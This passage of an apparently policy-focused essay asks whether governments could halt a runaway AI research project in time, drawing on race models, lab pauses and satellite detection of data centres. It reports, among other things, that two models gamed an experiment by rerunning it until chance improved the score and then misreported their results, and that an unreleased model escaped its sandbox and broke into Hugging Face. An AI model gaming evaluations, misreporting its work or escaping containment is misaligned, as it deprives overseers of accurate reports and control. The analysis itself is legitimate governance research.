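A harder objection to answer is that a company thirty years ahead of its own country has only what it can buy or make there, without the better ships, guns and factories of a country thirty years ahead of its rivals. A modern company sent back to the 1990s might not be able to conquer the country it landed in. One critic thought that such a firm's good products would attract attention until the authorities nationalised, taxed or copied it. Kokotajlo himself thought a decisive advantage was significantly more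 likely if a state was involved. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about rival countries than about private companies, but it does show that officials cannot rely on gradual progress to keep a company's lead small.

### How fast research was moving in late 2026

AI could not yet do AI research by itself in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two leading models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a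 better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly.

Newer models had probably read about the human method during training but still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 article on two case studies, reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that the tests that agents do well on are mostly narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

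AI can speed up research before it can do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

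The acceleration is better established than its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the speed-up came from one good method and need not cause further acceleration.

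OpenAI's own figures appear to show a sharper acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR and found that, on a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

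This does not mean that AI research at OpenAI had become seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. That makes the earlier trend an unusually low baseline. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI ability show no matching break.

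Forecasts from this evidence differ by years. METR's *Notes* include a simple model from February 2026 in which AI does 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later extrapolation from Anthropic's data that puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027.

### The timing condition

Let *T* be the time between the day AI takes over a company's research and the day the government can no longer stop the company at a price it would pay. The government succeeds only if

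*t*(see) + *t*(believe) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

where each *t* is the time that one of the four steps takes. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that officials need five months to see a sign, as in the scenario at the beginning, and three months to believe it. Three months is about as long as METR's staff spent at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. Allow six months for a decision and four for action, though governments have sometimes been much faster or slower. The total is 18 months.

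For *T*, we assume that a company is beyond control once its software has doubled in efficiency seven times. This threshold is arbitrary, but it allows a comparison with the table.

- **Slow case:** *r* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes nine months, so *T* is 112 months. The government finishes with almost eight years to spare.
- **Fast case:** *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes four and a half months, so *T* is 14 months. The government is four months late.

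In the fast case, deciding and acting take ten of the 14 months, so officials must be convinced by the end of the fourth. If AI took over the research at the beginning of June, the deadline for convincing them would be the end of September, but the employee in the scenario does not speak up until November. Believing the employee at once would save only three months, which is not enough. Seeing the first sign immediately would save five, and the government would finish with a month to spare. Deciding in advance what to do could also save up to six months.

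Each of a government's options has its own deadline, although the condition treats *T* as a single date. Seizing a company's headquarters no longer stops the project once working copies of the weights exist elsewhere, and cutting off new chips does little once the company can get what it needs from those it has. A government that misses the deadline for a mild measure may still have time for a harsh one. Acting also tends to take longer the later it begins, because there are more copies to find and more customers who would suffer.

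Officials would not know *T* while it was running, and even well-informed outsiders can be late to recognise that a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to private data and published this judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. In the fast case, a delay that long would take up more than a quarter of the time available.

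## How a development race changes the timing

The deadlines in the previous section were for a company working alone. But several companies are trying to build AGI, and their governments are also competing with one another. Competition can change how fast the research goes, how far ahead the leader gets, and how willing officials are to interfere.

### Running to stay in place

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice runs with the Red Queen until she is exhausted, then finds they are still under the tree where they started. The Queen tells her that it takes "all the running you can do" to stay where you are. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the scene to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a group of related organisms, a lineage that had lasted many millions of years seemed about as likely to die out as one that had just appeared. He proposed that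 a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so its own improvements never make it safe.

William Barnett and Morten Hansen later applied the idea to companies in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996), a study of banks in Illinois. A bank that is losing customers looks for a better way of working. If it finds one, its rivals lose customers and have to improve too, so all the banks get better and none stays ahead for long.

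In a winner-takes-all race, by contrast, a lead of a few weeks can decide who gets the entire prize. People who fear that one AI company could come to dominate the world usually have this kind of race in mind.

If AI companies are in a Red Queen race, where each advances quickly but none pulls away, no single company gets far enough ahead to overpower the state, which could also call on the others for help. But the government may still fall behind all of them. Suppose four companies stay within a month of each other for two years while officials fall further behind. Shutting down the leading company would then gain the government at most a month, because the next company would soon reach the same point. To gain more, the government would have to act against all four at once, including any that are abroad.

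One kind of race can also turn into the other. In the fast case from the previous section, AI does the research, *r* is 2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months. If a company starts one month ahead of an identical rival, its software is at first about 17 per cent more efficient than the rival's. By the leader's seventh doubling, each doubling takes little more than two weeks, so the same one-month lead makes its software nearly three times as efficient. Officials who had watched the companies stay level for years might see no reason to expect this.

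### Safety as something to trade for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how racing affects the care that developers take. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

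A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

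*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability, able teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. As long as *µ* is no more than *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − *µn* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ. The leader has to cut its precautions until the second team would no longer gain by cutting its own far enough to overtake, which happens when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. When *µ* is at least *e*, the chance of disaster is

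1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*)

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, the three formulas give 25, 50 and 52 per cent. The table adds a case with less enmity and another with more teams, both with *µ* = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
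| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Information is dangerous in this model mainly when the race is close. If two bitter rivals know that they are only 0.1 apart, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and disaster is 90 per cent likely. If they knew nothing, both would choose a safety level of 0.75. A leader that knows it is a full point ahead takes every precaution. Companies therefore have the most reason to be careless in a close race, which is also the kind of race that stops one company from dominating.

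The table gives only limited support to an argument against making companies publish their progress. Most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability, which no government could prevent, since developers test their own models. Learning about rivals raises the danger by two percentage points in the first row and lowers it by about four in the second. The model also doesn't include a government. A company could report its progress to officials in confidence, without informing its rivals, and nothing in the model implies that this would make the race more dangerous.

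### When both sides would accelerate

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss *c* on both, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

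Everything then depends on whether

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 74, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

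If *c* is 40, a country that accelerates alone expects a payoff of only 44, less than it would get from a mutual slowdown, so neither country has a reason to break one. But a country that slows down while its rival races expects −4, compared with 20 if it races too. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, and to avoid it each country needs to be confident that the other will slow down.

A second version of the model adds time. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect smaller benefits from the AI they already have. Those benefits are *C* each if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. With fixed strategies, mutual caution holds if

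((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

In the example with *c* = 10, the second bracket is 14. Caution has to yield only about 0.74 more per round than racing when AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 14 more when the chance is 50 per cent. Countries that think the prize outweighs the risk will therefore find restraint harder as AGI approaches, which is a reason to make agreements early. For countries that think the risk is greater, the bracket is negative, and the approach of AGI strengthens the case for restraint.

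The model assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, but this assumption is in doubt when a private project might surprise its own government. A state could sign an agreement in good faith and unknowingly break it because a company on its territory had sped up development. Abraham and colleagues list private firms among the actors that future versions of the model should include.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

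Finance theory usually advises investors to wait when a project is very uncertain. David Tan, an economist, asked why the United States and China do the opposite with AGI. The model in Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, has two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises *π*, the probability that the AI is safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy gains *V*. If not, both players lose *D*. Deployment costs *I*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

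- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

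With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, a player rushes to deploy once *V* passes 1.25, though the gamble is worth taking only when *V* is above 6.25. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse (*D* = 200), the gamble is worth taking only above 51.25, but the player still rushes once *V* passes 1.25. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", an AI disaster too small to end the race, would not slow it unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

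The result is worse if each player believes it is the more careful one. Leading then adds a benefit of *D* times the difference in safety, because it keeps a more reckless rival from deploying. If a company rates its own AI as 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's as 70 per cent, that benefit is 2 in the example, twice the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

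One remedy is to make the leader liable for a catastrophe. Tan's thresholds imply that in a strict winner-takes-all race, this liability would have to equal the whole cost to society. (His separate formula for the liability gives zero in that case, which contradicts the thresholds.) No company could pay that much, so the law would have to require the money or insurance beforehand. Another remedy is to share the prize, because a follower who was sure of half would have no reason to rush.

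The cancellation depends on the assumption that the follower's payoff is what a player gets when its rival deploys at that moment. If both waited, neither would suffer the catastrophe yet, and *π* would keep rising. The model therefore describes players who are sure that the other is about to go first, but explains less about how they became sure. Tan does consider verification. Proof that a rival is years away would let the leader slow down, but proof that the leader is about to finish could push the laggard into deploying something unsafe.

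### What this does to a government's response

A race mostly leaves a government less time to respond. In the previous section's example, officials need 18 months to see, believe, decide and act. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes nine months, they finish ten months before the company is beyond control. Suppose competition leads staff to work longer hours, skip tests and hand research to models sooner, which cuts the first doubling to six months. The government's margin then falls to less than a month.

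Competition also slows development in some ways, because rivals divide the available chips and hide discoveries that others must then make again. A single national project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would pool chips and discoveries, so a government that ended the race by merging the companies might make AGI arrive sooner, although it would at least be involved in the project.

Officials also take longer to decide when they regard a company as a national champion, whose success they count as the country's own. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. After such a plan, an official who wants to halt an American company's research has to show both that the research is dangerous and that China will not take the lead. The second claim may be impossible to prove in time because it depends on a foreign country's secret work. Companies have a strong incentive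 to raise the risk of losing the lead to China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security.

The race helps officials in one way, by giving rivals reasons to report on each other. Rivals know what a breakthrough would look like, hire one another's former staff, and have the most to lose if someone else wins. Amazon's warning about the safeguards on Fable 5 showed how quickly a tip from inside the industry can get Washington to act, although Amazon was also Anthropic's business partner. In the scenario, officials go five months without any sign of the project, and a tip from a well-placed rival could shorten that by several months.

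But officials would have to discount such tips, since a company that is falling behind gains from any investigation of the leader. The time a tip saves in spotting a sign could be lost while officials decide whether to believe it. A rival that had reached the same point might also say nothing, because new rules would bind it too. Rivals are therefore most likely to report a project when one company has pulled ahead, and least likely when the whole field is advancing faster than the government can keep up.

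### A problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who want America to race for superintelligence, but conclude that it should not. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, they argue, a state that saw its rival close to building it might attack the project, even at the risk of war. An AI that powerful would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. And whoever controlled it could dominate their own country, so winning the race might end a country's democracy.

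If racing is that dangerous, each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. Following their description, a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which doesn't fit the text.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* should do the same if

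10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above one in nine. Verification would not need to be nearly perfect to give a state that much confidence.

Trust is harder to establish with other numbers. Katzke and Futerman also imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A US government that regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction would build its own. It would hold back only if inspectors could lower its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 per cent.

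This is the same game as the RAND model when *c* is large, so the two papers differ less than their titles suggest. They differ on how the danger of racing compares with the advantage of winning, and governments can differ on that too. If Washington thinks *c* is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing will race and Washington will have to follow.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and because it would be separate from ordinary civilian AI. The first reason still holds, but the second is now much weaker. The leading companies use general-purpose models both to serve customers and to speed up their own research, and satellite images cannot show which of these a data centre is being used for. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if better algorithms let developers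 build superintelligence with much less computing power, as would happen in a software intelligence explosion.

They also assume that states are well informed about superintelligence. Two governments could trust each other completely and still be surprised by a company. To keep its promise under a treaty, each government would have to learn what its own companies were doing, and this is the main way a treaty would help governments stop a private project in time.

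### Restraint among companies in late 2026

The second half of 2026 offered a rough test of these models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) adds that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

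OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September, for eleven days according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In Tan's model, a warning shot should not have slowed anyone. One explanation is that the break-in exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and regulation, so the company bore part of the harm itself. But the pauses were short, and a company can accept a delay of eleven days but not of a year.

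At a staff meeting in September, Altman also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the labs might find it difficult to agree. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that days later he publicly backed "pacing", a term he took from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The idea is to keep models from advancing faster than people's ability to control them.

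In their November essay, Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss described in the previous section, as the measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

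In the RAND model, these omissions matter more than the choice of measure, because a lab that expects its rivals to cheat will speed up. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body could check for cheating, but it does not exist.

Pachocki had already proposed perplexity as a shared measure on 22 November, in the article that published OpenAI's loss record. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Trust might begin this way, with one company revealing something of value and a rival doing the same. Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly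 where the company stood. In the Armstrong model, that is a risk if the figures show that the companies are level.

Kaplan argued, however, that loss makes a poor limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. A company could stop pretraining at the limit, use its chips for reinforcement learning instead, and have a far more capable model that still complied. Loss is more promising as a warning to officials. A developer knows its model's loss long before release, and Kaplan notes that it helps forecast how strong the model will be. Officials would need a way to check the figure and to compare companies on the same text, since OpenAI's published results were measured on its own private code.

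An agreement among a few American companies would also leave out much of the field. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

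The advisory may be an argument against speeding up, although it sounds like the opposite. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the Chinese companies have narrowed the gap. If that is right, their progress depends partly on the leading American models, and an American slowdown would slow them as well. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development told Reuters that distillation was only one factor among several, in which case America would lose more of its lead by pausing.

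Distillation also gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves, since a rival can't copy the answers of a model it can't query. A government that urges companies to guard against Chinese copying may therefore encourage the internal use that it finds hardest to see.

The two governments talked about AI more than before. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott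 Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These talks fit the trust dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma, since governments determined to race no matter what the other did would gain little from an incident channel. But the talks still fall far short of what Katzke and Futerman envision. Neither government announced any inspections, and the only specific promise concerned armies, so an AI company in either country could hand all its research over to its models without breaking that promise.

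## What outsiders can see and what stays inside the company

There are no treaty inspectors, so a government that wants to know how far a company has got must start with what anyone can see from outside. A large frontier AI project is hard to miss because it needs so much hardware, electricity and money. But outsiders can judge what a company could do with its computers far better than what it is doing with them.

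### The outward signs of a large project

| Sign | Who sees it first | When | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Around three months before the chips are running | How much compute a company could have |
| Power use | The electricity utility | When the company asks for a connection | The rough size of a site |
| Construction | Neighbours, permit offices, anyone with satellite images | From the clearing of the land | Location, size and likely completion date |
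| Borrowing | Banks and bond investors | Before the company spends the money | How fast it plans to grow |
| Hiring | Recruits and rivals | Within weeks | Which skills it wants |
| Financial filings | Everyone | Each quarter, or when a company first lists its shares | Spending, debts and large contracts |

Chipmakers know the most, but they seldom publish sales by customer. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI had to estimate chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so other suppliers' records can help reveal an unannounced site.

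Utilities learn about large data centers early because few buildings need so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needed for 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, more than twice what a small city such as Albany, New York, needs.

Spending is the most public sign of an AGI project. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, these four companies and Oracle were on course in June to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations would bring in. They would have to cover the difference from savings or with money from lenders or investors, who would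 want to know what it was for. But most of these companies also rent computing power to others, so their totals don't show how much goes to any one AGI project.

Filings are precise but late. SpaceX had to describe its business to investors before it listed its shares in June 2026, and its filing gave processor counts and power figures for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By then, the first 110,000 processors there had been running for more than six months, since about October 2025.

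Hiring is the hardest sign to interpret. A burst of recruitment usually means a project is growing, and rivals notice quickly because they are losing staff to it. But a company whose models had taken over its research might stop hiring researchers, and from outside it would look much like a company in trouble.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Satellites have made construction easy to follow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a public database of large AI data centres in November 2025, starting with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. The database now covers 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking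 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that only paying clients can see its model.

A search for an AI data centre usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, and looked through satellite images of the county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The generators burn diesel, so they normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and the power each can supply.

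Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch's formula is

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. From the size of the fans, Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while the water flow stated in a permit implied about 212.

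The method can also produce large errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook one kind of cooler for another. Epoch calculates that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is the largest site Epoch AI has found. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster of chips to around 19 October, less than eight months later. By mid-June 2026 the site had cost an estimated $35.8 billion. Epoch's latest figures are 1,246 megawatts of IT power and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch's usual rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would have cost about $47 billion. The processor counts in SpaceX's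 filing were consistent with the cooling equipment visible from above.

Foreign governments can do this too, without asking permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and chip supply information to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is less than 6 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

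Outsiders who know the size of a site may still not know who is using it, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing power of xAI's first Memphis data centre. Anyone still watching that building to judge xAI's progress would have been measuring a competitor's resources. Colossus 2 now serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner.

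### The turbines in Memphis

The Memphis sites are also a good test of how quickly outsiders can establish a physical fact that a company and local officials would rather not discuss. Much of the public record comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers are suing xAI, so the center is presenting one side of the case.

According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the local Chamber of Commerce announced Colossus 1 on 5 June 2024. Residents then noticed rows of gas turbines that xAI had brought in to generate electricity. On 1 August the law centre asked the county health department for the turbines' permits and learned that the department had none on file. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April the law centre obtained aerial photographs that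 showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, so the law centre obtained thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation.

In June 2025 the law centre gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and xAI removed the turbines that had no permit. Getting a reliable count had taken ten months from the announcement, and getting the turbines removed had taken about a year.

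To power Colossus 2, xAI installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the law centre, the first public sign that they were running came in November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise. But Epoch's record of the site shows several turbines in place on 8 September and apparently connected by 19 October. Unlike neighbours, people using satellite images have to know where to look.

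Even then, counts of xAI's turbines differed. According to Cleanview, a data company, the groups suing xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines in Southaven, the state later confirmed 46, and Cleanview itself counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may be because xAI kept adding turbines.

The lawsuit concerns 27 turbines that allegedly lacked permits. It seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A year at that rate would cost xAI about $45 million, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a ruling against xAI could harm national security, according to ChatAI's *Justice Department Sides With xAI in Fight Over Data Center Pollution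 Claims* (2026). *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, reports that in October a judge rejected the department's attempt to end the case and then denied xAI's motion to dismiss.

A few determined outsiders, with a records request and a small plane, were able to establish what was standing in a field even when the mayor contradicted them. It helped that the law requires permits for turbines, but no permit requires a company to disclose what its chips are computing. The electricity helped to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the photographs and court papers would not have helped an official guess how capable the next Grok would be.

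### Finding a hidden site

xAI may have been evasive about its turbines, but it never hid its data centres. A project that did try to hide would be harder to find, and several researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have estimated how much harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can find most data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, if nobody is hiding them. Colossus 2 is more than a hundred times that size. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. They think an owner could hide even a site of about 100 megawatts, though it would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

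Counting chips also gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips were as powerful as an H100, together they would have about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2.

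A more optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they agreed to do so. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, and the group calculates that a secret project with so few would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But *Additional research for Plan A* notes substantial uncertainty about such projects and says that team members had different intuitions. The estimate also assumes that both governments open their records and admit each other's auditors, which they have not agreed to do.

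These figures are shares of the world's chips, and the chance of finding one particular hidden site is a different quantity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) comes closer to it by estimating how many physical inspections in the United States would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. The general principle is simple. If inspectors choose at random from a list on which a fraction *f* of the buildings contain hidden chips, the chance that they find at least one such building in *n* visits is

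1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fraction *f* of buildings contain hidden chips, inspectors who choose buildings at random need about 3/*f* visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. They need about 300 visits if one building in a hundred contains hidden chips, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand does. A tip or a supplier's record that rules out nine-tenths of the buildings therefore reduces the number of visits needed by the same proportion.

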